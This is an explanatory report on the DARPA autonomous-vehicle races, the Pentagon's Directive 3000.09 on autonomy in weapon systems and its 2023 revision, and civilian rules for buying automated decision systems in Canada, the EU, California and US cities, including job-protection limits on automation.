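*Caroline* (2014), an account by a German team that competed in 2007, describes the 2004 result as very disappointing. DARPA then made it harder to enter, and its staff visited the teams to see the vehicles before the qualifying rounds. Nineteen months after the first race, all but one of the 23 vehicles in the 2005 final went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004. Stanford's car, Stanley, finished first, averaging about 19 miles per hour on a course with tunnels and more than 100 sharp turns. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles followed within 20 minutes, and a team sponsored by a Louisiana insurance company came fourth. The fifth vehicle, a truck from the military manufacturer Oshkosh, took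 almost 13 hours.

The 2007 race moved to streets, a change *Caroline* links to the urban combat American forces then faced. Vehicles had to obey traffic rules and merge with other cars, according to *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022). *Autonomous Driving* (Berger and Rumpe, 2014) reports that 89 teams entered and 11 reached the final. This time DARPA also gave 11 of the entrants $1 million each in advance instead of relying on the prize alone, so the race was partly an ordinary research program.

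DARPA got a lot for its money. The 2005 prize was about a tenth of one percent of what the Pentagon planned to spend on ground robots in fiscal 2007 to 2013. The comparison somewhat understates what the vehicles cost, because universities and sponsors paid for them and losing teams covered their own costs. The rules also left no room for the informal waivers that can weaken an ordinary contract. To qualify for the prize, a vehicle had to cross the finish line in time without help. None did in 2004, so DARPA kept its million dollars.

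Private companies gained most from the races. Google hired the leaders of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, according to *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Sebastian Thrun of Stanford started the company's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Chris Urmson, technical director of the Carnegie Mellon team, also worked on it and later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. *TUM autonomous motorsport* lists Waymo, Zoox and Cruise among the self-driving vehicle companies founded after the races. *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (2026) credits the races with technologies now in commercial use, though the paper argues for more such challenges. Without a comparison group, the effect of the races is hard to isolate, and cheaper sensors and better software would probably have led companies to self-driving cars eventually. Still, the careers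 of Thrun and Urmson are fairly direct evidence that the races sped this up.

Progress after the races was slower than the finishing times might have led people to expect. Berger and Rumpe reviewed the finalists' research from the following five years and concluded that software engineering in particular still needed work before mass-market cars could drive themselves safely in cities.

The Army got much less from the races than Google did. Pentagon officials wrote in 2009 that the races had produced breakthroughs in sensors that could also help unmanned aircraft and vessels. But DARPA does research and does not equip the Army. Its prizes came without orders for vehicles, so the team that won in 2005 by crossing a desert had no military customer waiting.

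### War, targets and the missing autonomy

Wartime demand explains most of the growth in unmanned aircraft. Commanders in the field ranked reconnaissance first among the jobs they wanted unmanned systems to do, and the services bought aircraft that could do it. *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013) found that the expansion after 2001 had focused on fairly cheap surveillance aircraft, often based on existing demonstration programs, for use against insurgents and terrorists with little air defense. If the one-third goals had driven the purchases, the money would have gone to stealthy strike aircraft, but the Pentagon broke up the program to build them while the surveillance fleet was growing.

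War also changed how the military bought ground robots. Commanders sent urgent requests, which officials could often meet by upgrading a robot or ordering more of an existing one. This worked well for bomb disposal, but the military still needed a long-term budget. DVIDS's *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* summarizes a later Pentagon roadmap that still called for unmanned systems to become regular budgeted programs.

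The goals had some effect. They brought DARPA money, and the Pentagon set up a task force in 2001 to coordinate its planning for unmanned aircraft. They may also have made officials more willing to buy drones when the wars began, although this effect is hard to separate from that of the wars. Congress's influence is clearest in the combat aircraft project, but even that had started without the law and ended when the services' priorities changed.

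None of this gave contractors much reason to build machines that made their own decisions. Congress accepted remote control in 2000 and did not mention autonomy in its 2006 preference. Remote control also worked in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy could not easily shoot down a Predator or cut its satellite link. Pilots and camera operators could fly it from the United States, with only a small crew near the battlefield. Some aircraft could follow a programmed route, but people chose the route and watched the screens. The Pentagon had stopped developing an aircraft to fight its way past air defenses, which would have needed more autonomy because it could lose contact with its operators. Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official responsible for unmanned systems, was still describing such an aircraft as a future prospect when Gilmore reported, in *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned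 Systems*, that artificial intelligence "may one day" allow "thinking" aircraft to suppress enemy air defenses.

The technology for unmanned ground vehicles was not ready. Some of the urgent requests were for things no robot could then do, so the Pentagon paid for research instead of sending equipment. The requests ranged from scouting for infantry to driving in convoys. A supply truck in Iraq had to deal with pedestrians, damaged roads and bomb attacks, none of which the vehicles had faced in the Mojave Desert or on a closed air base.

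In the 2009 roadmap, Pentagon officials expected computers to handle many steps in firing a weapon. But they expected a human operator to keep control of the decision to fire for a "significant period into the future", until the department had settled questions of law, rules of engagement and safety. This was a planning assumption, and no department-wide purchasing rule yet covered what a program office should do if a contractor offered a weapon that could choose its own targets.

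## The Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012–2023

On November 21, 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which gave program offices their first department-wide rules for weapons that can choose their own targets. The directive sets design and testing requirements for weapons with autonomous functions, and top officials must approve some of these weapons before full development and again before use. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor orders anyone to buy them. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023.

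The directive binds Pentagon officials and commanders, and applies to contractors only through their contracts. Manufacturers still have good reason to meet its requirements, because the military cannot field a weapon that fails to get a required approval. Other agencies do not have to follow the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and that no government-wide policy covers law enforcement or border control.

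### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how advanced the technology is. Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also chooses its own targets, but its operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

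The 2012 version did not define "specific target group". An officer could have argued that "enemy tanks" was such a group, and therefore that a weapon hunting for any enemy tank was only semi-autonomous. The 2023 version limits the term to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a type of target, such as a particular model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the revision's most significant clarification.

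Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they searched for the tanks one by one.

Weapons of every class must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". A 2018 U.S. government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon,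 which can then operate autonomously. The standard therefore does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials left the phrase out on purpose because it suggests constant supervision that even existing guided missiles do not get.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. That is a serious weakness in a buying rule, because testers cannot measure whether a level is appropriate as they can measure a computer's power use. The requirements for the controls are easier to test. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A test team can check this by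 watching soldiers use the controls.

### Testing without a pass mark

Every weapon the directive covers must go through verification and validation, which check that its hardware and software meet their specifications and do the intended job. It must also go through operational testing, in which its intended users try it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and show that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time its commander intended. If it can't finish in time, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.

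Testing continues after the first operational trials. When a contractor changes the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work and look for any new "operating state", roughly a new condition the software can be in. Each new state can require its own tests, and a large enough change can require repeating operational tests on the whole weapon.

The 2023 version added several requirements. A commander must be able to limit the weapon's attacks to a geographic area as well as a period of time. According to Scharre, this means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in either. Testers must confirm that a weapon's AI can be reprogrammed quickly, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes that call for new tests. The testing rules now apply to every purchasing route, including fast ones that top officials would not normally oversee.

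The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Officials must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on minimum thresholds for reliability. In the 2012 version, testing had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. Since 2023 it has had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do, which both Scharre and Human Rights Watch consider weaker. The new wording is probably more realistic, because no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but it also gives officials more room to accept a weapon with mediocre test results.

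### Senior review and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons also need *senior review*, in which three top officials must approve the weapon at each of two stages.

| Stage | Who had to approve from 2012 | Who has had to approve since 2023 | Some of what they must verify now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design allows human judgment and limits attacks in time and area; the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
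| Before fielding | The same three | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Tests took place in realistic conditions; operators have adequate training; programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly; a full legal review is complete |

Formal development begins only after research, prototypes and early experiments, so the Pentagon can pay a contractor to build and try out an autonomous weapon without senior review. But a unit that puts a prototype into operational use is fielding it.

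Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming, against equipment.

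The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or cyber capabilities. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version listed the three reviewing officials who could request a waiver with "and". The 2023 version uses "or", so a single official can now make the request. The 2012 clause also protected the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 clause drops that exception, but another part of the directive still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver does not cover testing. A weapon with a waiver must therefore still pass its tests and legal review, but without three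 senior officials checking that it has. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define "urgent".

### What else the 2023 revision changed

DoD ManTech reported that a Pentagon official called the 2012 policy "fundamentally sound" but due for some tweaks. Several of the tweaks made it harder for program offices to overlook a required review. Scharre writes that until 2023, the buying process did not require a program office to ask whether its weapon needed review, and it was unclear which office to approach. Program offices must now document any decision that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. A new working group advises them and, according to Horowitz, quoted in Breaking Defense (2023), prepares the paperwork for the senior officials, who still decide. The 2006 preference for unmanned systems had no such mechanism.

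A weapon that has already passed senior review now needs another if changes to its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings take it outside the original approval. An existing weapon that gains an autonomous mode also needs senior review, unless an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch connects this to an old criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

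Other changes loosened the rules. The exemption for defensive weapons used to cover only weapons on the ship or at the base they protected, where people could shut them down by hand. It now also covers weapons elsewhere on a network. Breaking Defense pointed out that such a weapon could keep firing after its remote supervisor lost the connection. That might save lives if an enemy had jammed the network before a missile attack, or kill people if the weapon malfunctioned, as Patriot air defense launchers did in 2003. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one in which an operator can intervene, but it has no specific rule for a defensive weapon whose supervisor has lost contact.

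The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, and it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and an autonomous cannon and wanders near enemy tanks. It could fire at them without anyone having sought senior approval, as long as it did not target people, although the tanks would probably have people inside.

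Human Rights Watch also criticized a change in the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 one covers force "against" them. The group feared that designers could now ignore harm to civilians from strikes on legitimate targets. The concern seems overstated, because the new definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

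### Three weapons in the flow chart

The 2023 version includes a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon avoids the review if it fits one of the four exemptions or an earlier approval covers it. Otherwise the three officials review it, and the program must stop if they do not approve the weapon.

The Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic mode when there are too many threats for a person to track, as Horowitz describes. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon because it picks targets and fires by itself. It is still exempt from senior review because a crew supervises it, it shoots at equipment and it defends a crewed ship. On an uncrewed vessel, the same gun would have needed senior approval under the 2012 directive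 but would not under the 2023 version. A gun meant to select people as targets would need the review under either version.

A homing missile that a pilot launches at a selected enemy aircraft is semi-autonomous, so it does not need senior review. Missiles that switch on their sensors only after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the sensor will find only the chosen target, so the classification depends on training as well as hardware. Horowitz imagines a future missile that uses image recognition to find its target where jamming prevents any contact after launch. He argues that the commander who authorized the attack and the pilot who fired have exercised human judgment. That would satisfy the directive's general standard, but the missile's class would depend on what the pilot fired it at. It would be semi-autonomous if the pilot fired it at a particular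 group of bombers, but autonomous and subject to review if the pilot fired it into an area to hit whatever enemy aircraft it found there.

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that waits over an area and then dives into a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters by itself, and according to Just Security it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A U.S. program office that wanted a similar weapon could not use any of the exemptions. The weapon uses explosive force, and it is aimed at a type of target, enemy radars, rather than a specific group. Adding a supervisor who could call off the dive would not help, because supervised weapons are exempt only when they defend something, and this one attacks. Before formal development, the office would have to satisfy the three officials that the weapon would keep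 to its assigned time and area, and that its design took account of risks to things such as civilian radars. It would need a second approval before any unit used the weapon.

The office could avoid all this by having an operator approve each target, as long as nobody intended the weapon to have an autonomous mode. A commander who later wanted to let the weapon choose its own targets would need senior approval.

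### What the public knows about the reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Breaking Defense explained the 2019 statement by suggesting that either no program had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or those that did may have received waivers. Scharre's account of the old buying process suggests that a program office could also have treated a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous without anyone checking.

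Pentagon officials became less open once the revised version took effect. Five days later, one told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop much the same answer that September (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). But a month earlier, a senior official had told DefenseScoop at a conference that "we have started that process" and indicated that the details were classified. This is the best public evidence that at least one weapon had entered senior review by then, though the official could have meant only that the department had begun to use the new procedures.

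*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the U.S. defense act for fiscal 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to send the congressional defense committees a yearly list of the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, refused, excused from review or begun to review. The first list was due on December 31, 2025. The Secretary may put material in a classified annex, so the committees could learn much more than the public. According to the legislation database AGORA, the defense act for fiscal 2026 added a duty to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

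Almost three months after the first list was due, the Congressional Research Service was still reporting that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons. Just Security later found no reports that the U.S. military had authorized offensive weapons of this kind for use, and no official denial that it had.

### Did the directive keep operators in the decision?

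Because a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review, the directive gave designers a reason to leave the choice of target to a person. Anduril, a U.S. defense company, makes a loitering munition called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive may have influenced this design, but the Altius alone is not enough evidence to conclude that it did. According to Just Security, militaries also limit autonomy because the technology remains unreliable.

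Some officials believed the policy was stricter than it was. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called him "simply wrong". The mistake mattered because the directive already allowed supervised autonomous weapons, without senior review, for defending bases against drones. An office that believed otherwise could have asked contractors for less autonomy than the rules permitted.

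Other accounts agree. Lawfare reported that some Pentagon leaders treated the review as, in effect, a barrier to autonomous systems. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that many people in the department had thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and that such myths were still slowing their development. His office rewrote the directive, which gives him some reason to blame its readers instead, but the CSIS and Lawfare accounts support him. Outsiders misread it too. ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, complained in an early critique, *US killer robot policy*, that some people took the directive for a ten-year moratorium. The confusion continued after the revision. In a 2026 statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official still attributed to the directive the principle that an operator has always been "in the loop", a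 phrase that does not appear in it.

There is also a good case that the directive changed little. As far as officials have disclosed, no weapon went through senior review in the directive's first decade. Horowitz himself describes the review criteria as requirements any weapon should already meet. The most advanced projects, such as the Air Force's autonomous aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experiments in early 2023, so the review did not yet apply to them. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had also been largely satisfied with remote control.

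The lack of reviews does not show whether designers stayed below the threshold on purpose or never came near it. A program that dropped an autonomous mode to avoid the review would be much better evidence of deliberate avoidance, but no such program appears in these accounts. The most likely explanation is that immature technology and satisfied commanders were the main limits for most of the decade, and that the directive's reputation then made some offices more cautious than its text required.

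### Software that picks targets

In June 2026, the White House ordered an update of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published after that order, argues that officials still apply the directive with a drone or missile in mind. Software can increasingly combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike, while the drone only carries out the order. CSIS wants the directive's definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons.

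One reply is that the existing definition already does this, so officials need only apply it. The definition is functional, as CSIS acknowledges, and depends on whether an operator selects the target, not on what the system is made of. If a program chose a target and sent a drone to destroy it without anyone's approval, the program and the drone together would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior review.

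This reply works for software that controls a weapon directly, but not for software that only advises. The directive covers only weapon systems, a term it takes from a separate Pentagon dictionary, and the 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends targets to an officer may therefore fall outside it. This could be true of the Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting and became a formal Pentagon program in March 2026. If an officer approves each of its recommendations, the missiles fired as a result are semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even if the officer had only a few seconds to look at each target. CSIS's definition would not change this, because a person would still have intervened. To cover such cases, the Pentagon would have to set requirements for the targeting software itself, such as how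 often it may be wrong and how much time and information the officer must have before approving a strike.

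## Limits and impact checks on buying automation, 2019–2026

The Pentagon directive either requires senior review of a weapon or exempts it. In 2019, Canada's government introduced a more graduated check for civilian software. Officials score each system that helps make decisions affecting people, and systems with higher scores need more safeguards. Since then, European procurement specialists have written contract terms for AI purchases, an engineering association has written standards, and California has written disclosure rules. Congress went further for cargo equipment, as did New York State for state offices, by restricting automation that eliminates workers' jobs.

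### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to systems that departments built or bought after April 1, 2020, and to older ones that they change significantly. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems.

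A Pentagon weapon does not need senior review if a person selects each target. Canada's rules still cover software when an officer makes the final decision, even if the program only summarizes an applicant's file for the officer. They do not cover a chatbot that directs people to government websites. They would therefore probably cover the benefits chatbot described earlier if it assessed whether applicants qualified, but not if it only told them where to look.

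The department first fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points, and questions about the effects on people account for 52. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal.

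A department that scores at least 80% on the safeguards, which takes 62 points, can deduct 15% from its risk score. A lower safeguard score earns no deduction. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. For example, a system with 90 risk points is at 53%, or Level III. With 62 safeguard points its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The main requirements at each level in the 2023 text were:

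| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
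| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 15% deduction can remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. This gives departments a strong reason to add safeguards, but it also lets them replace a human decision-maker with good record-keeping and consultation.

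The department repeats the questionnaire before launch to check that the answers fit the system it actually built or bought, and publishes the result. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. A department that cannot meet a requirement must ask a government-wide review board for an exception.

The directive's 2023 text also affects contracts, because a department that buys proprietary software must obtain every released version and keep the right to test it, or have outsiders test it, for a specific audit, investigation or court case. This is a much stronger check than the seller's description. However, it works better for software that a department can keep a copy of than for a language model that runs on its developer's computers and changes often.

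Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the safeguard questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit. For the risk questions, it is a serious weakness when a department buys from a secretive seller, because withholding information can make the product look safer.

### An assessment of unemployment claims

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how a department answered an older version of the questionnaire. The department had built a model to sort the reviews it must do when new information arrives about an unemployment benefit claim. There are about 300,000 of these reviews each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a review would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the program can close those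 that would not change it.

The system scored 30 risk points, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of the 30 came from questions about data, such as whether the model used personal information and connected to other computer systems. The department rated the likely effects on claimants' rights, privacy, health and finances as "little to no impact", each worth one point. It also said the claimants were not particularly vulnerable. It answered six questions, including why the effects on rights and on privacy would be small, with the same two sentences about easing officers' workload.

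These answers are open to dispute. The department reported that the model identified no-change claims correctly 90% of the time, and that the worst case was closing the review of someone entitled to more money, an error that could matter a good deal to that person. Officers make random checks and redo the calculation if a claimant asks about the file. But Level I requires neither notice nor outside review, so a claimant may not know to ask. Government of Canada (2025) says that outside review examines the assessment itself, among other things, so the officials' low score meant that the check most likely to challenge that score was not required.

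The assessment was useful because, without it, the public would probably not know the model's accuracy, the worst case the department expected or the weaknesses in its record-keeping. The department admitted, for instance, that the system could not give reasons for its recommendations and that it had not consulted anyone outside the government.

### How many systems go through the check

Few Canadian systems have a published assessment. Joanna Redden of Western University spent two years compiling a list of 303 automated tools, nearly all federal, from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. In April 2024, the government's public register held 18 assessments, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. A Treasury Board spokesperson said many of the tools had no direct effect on individuals or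 businesses and so did not need an assessment. That explanation is fair for software that counts marine mammals in aerial photographs, but hard to verify for the rest.

The government released a fuller list in November 2025 (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 systems in this register and again found few completed assessments. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, 44% were still in development and 38% came from outside vendors. Microsoft supplied 46 of them. The register listed a border agency tool that uses 28 banks of personal data to flag travelers and goods, but included almost no information about how officers check its results. Das and colleagues could not find an entry for Chinook, a program immigration officials use to process visa applications, though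 it may appear under another name.

Departments must start an assessment during design but can wait until a system is about to launch to publish the final results. Systems that play no part in administrative decisions need no assessment. The small number of published assessments therefore does not show that departments broke the rule, but outsiders cannot confirm that they followed it, because the department that wants the software also makes the first judgment about whether the directive applies.

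The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) examined 433 AI systems that 70 government organizations used or had used. The organizations had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems, and the auditors found that organizations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The Dutch case involves different rules, but it supports the concern that officials who score their own projects will tend to rate them low risk.

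### Contract clauses, a standard and California's disclosure rules

Canada's questionnaire determines which checks a department should make, but the department still has to turn them into terms that a seller must meet. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a vague principle such as human oversight into requirements that a buyer can check. A buyer can make an override button a minimum requirement, compare bids on the quality of the system's explanations, and have its own staff try both before accepting the system. One example is case-handling software in which an official can override every recommendation and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

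The European Union's model contract clauses for AI follow a similar approach. Procurement specialists supported by the European Commission based them on terms that Amsterdam had developed, and released an updated set in March 2025. Under the full version, which is for high-risk systems, the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, supply technical documentation, keep logs, allow human oversight and accept audits. A lighter version covers other AI. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers still need an ordinary contract for matters such as price and liability.

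The clauses can take effect before the law they are modeled on. In June 2026, lawmakers postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for systems it treats as high-risk. The requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Until then, a city that wants audit rights over a benefits system has to get them by contract. A large city could probably do so, but a small one may get only the supplier's standard terms.

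IEEE, an international engineering association, published a voluntary standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025. It covers defining the problem, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring the system afterward. The first and last steps are probably the most useful, because a buyer in a hurry tends to skip them. But the standard does not set a minimum level of accuracy or safety, so an agency could follow every step and still accept a poor system.

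California relies more on disclosure. Under 2024 state guidelines, which followed an order by Governor Gavin Newsom, companies bidding for state contracts must report whether their offer includes generative AI, and agencies must assess its risks before buying. In March 2026 Newsom ordered officials to develop new certifications in which vendors would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. As with federal certifications, their legal value will depend on whether the claims in them are specific enough to be proved false.

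### What sellers tell local governments

The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, which asks vendors 23 open-ended questions and is used by many American local governments, is a good test of how much vendors disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined all 39 fact sheets submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

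The vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Of the 21 that reported no performance results, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Others gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported testing on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not use the sheets to compare two products.

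The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable list for buyers, and some vendors used theirs as advertising. Others feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws. Many also lacked the information because they had built their products on another company's language model and knew little about its training data. A clause requiring the vendor to disclose that data would help only if the vendor had to pass the same requirement on to the model's developer.

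The vendor's contractual duty to keep the sheet accurate gives a city little to enforce if the sheet has no performance figures. The coalition's review mainly checks whether the answers are complete. The sample is small and includes only vendors that chose to take part, so it may not be typical. Firms that avoid the coalition probably disclose even less.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that the sheet helped agencies start a conversation, and that vendors shared more once they trusted the buyer. They suggest still using it to prepare follow-up questions, and combining it with independent audits, trials and exchanges of experience between governments. This seems right, although a small city may have no one who can run a trial well. Even some officials who use the sheet did not want technical detail. One told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know whether the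 product solved the problem.

Many purchases also never reach the stage at which an agency would ask for a fact sheet. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven U.S. cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How US Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that cities often acquired AI outside competitive bidding, for example through purchases too small to require it, free trials, or contracts that another government had already negotiated. Vendors also added AI features to software that a city already used. A rule that applies only to formal solicitations would miss all of these. Canada's directive avoids much of this problem because it applies when a department uses a system on real clients, including in a pilot, regardless of how the department obtained the system.

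### Restrictions that protect jobs

The U.S. Port Infrastructure Development Program bars ports from spending federal grant money on fully automated cargo-handling equipment if the Secretary of Transportation determines that the equipment would cause a net loss of jobs at the port. The limit also covers equipment that workers operate or monitor remotely, such as a crane steered from an office. In 2000, by contrast, Congress counted remotely controlled vehicles toward its goals for unmanned systems.

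The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which provided $3 billion to cut pollution at ports, pays for zero-emission equipment only if humans operate it, and for technology only if humans maintain it. This condition is simpler than the net-loss test and easier to enforce because nobody has to predict job losses, but it also excludes a driverless electric truck that would eliminate no jobs.

Neither condition prohibits automation, because a terminal can still buy the equipment with its own money. GAO found in 2024 that the ten largest U.S. container ports all used some form of automation, with mixed effects on workers and performance. The effects of the grant conditions are hard to separate from those of union contracts. The longshore workers' contract for the East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated equipment, whoever pays for it, and has probably influenced what those ports buy more than the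 grant conditions have.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act in December 2024. As passed, it barred state agencies from using automated systems for public benefits, or for other decisions that materially affected people's rights or welfare, unless a trained person reviewed the decisions and had the authority to change them. It also required impact assessments and prohibited agencies from using such systems to dismiss employees, cut their regular hours or pay, or transfer their existing duties to a machine.

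Lawmakers narrowed the act early in 2025. The amended version relies mainly on an inventory of the state's AI and public lists of automated hiring tools, though it keeps the job protections. Those protections remove much of the financial reason to automate, because an agency cannot save money by replacing its current staff. It could still use AI to reduce a backlog or take on new work. Little public evidence exists so far on whether agencies have bought less AI as a result.

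### Protection, delay and paperwork

The argument for these rules is strongest where people cannot go elsewhere, as when they claim government benefits. Redden also argues for more public debate about which systems governments use, and that requires knowing that they exist. The job limits rest on a different claim, that taxpayers should not have to pay for equipment that puts other taxpayers out of work. That is a reasonable political choice, but neither condition tests whether the equipment would make a port safer or whether cheaper shipping would create jobs elsewhere.

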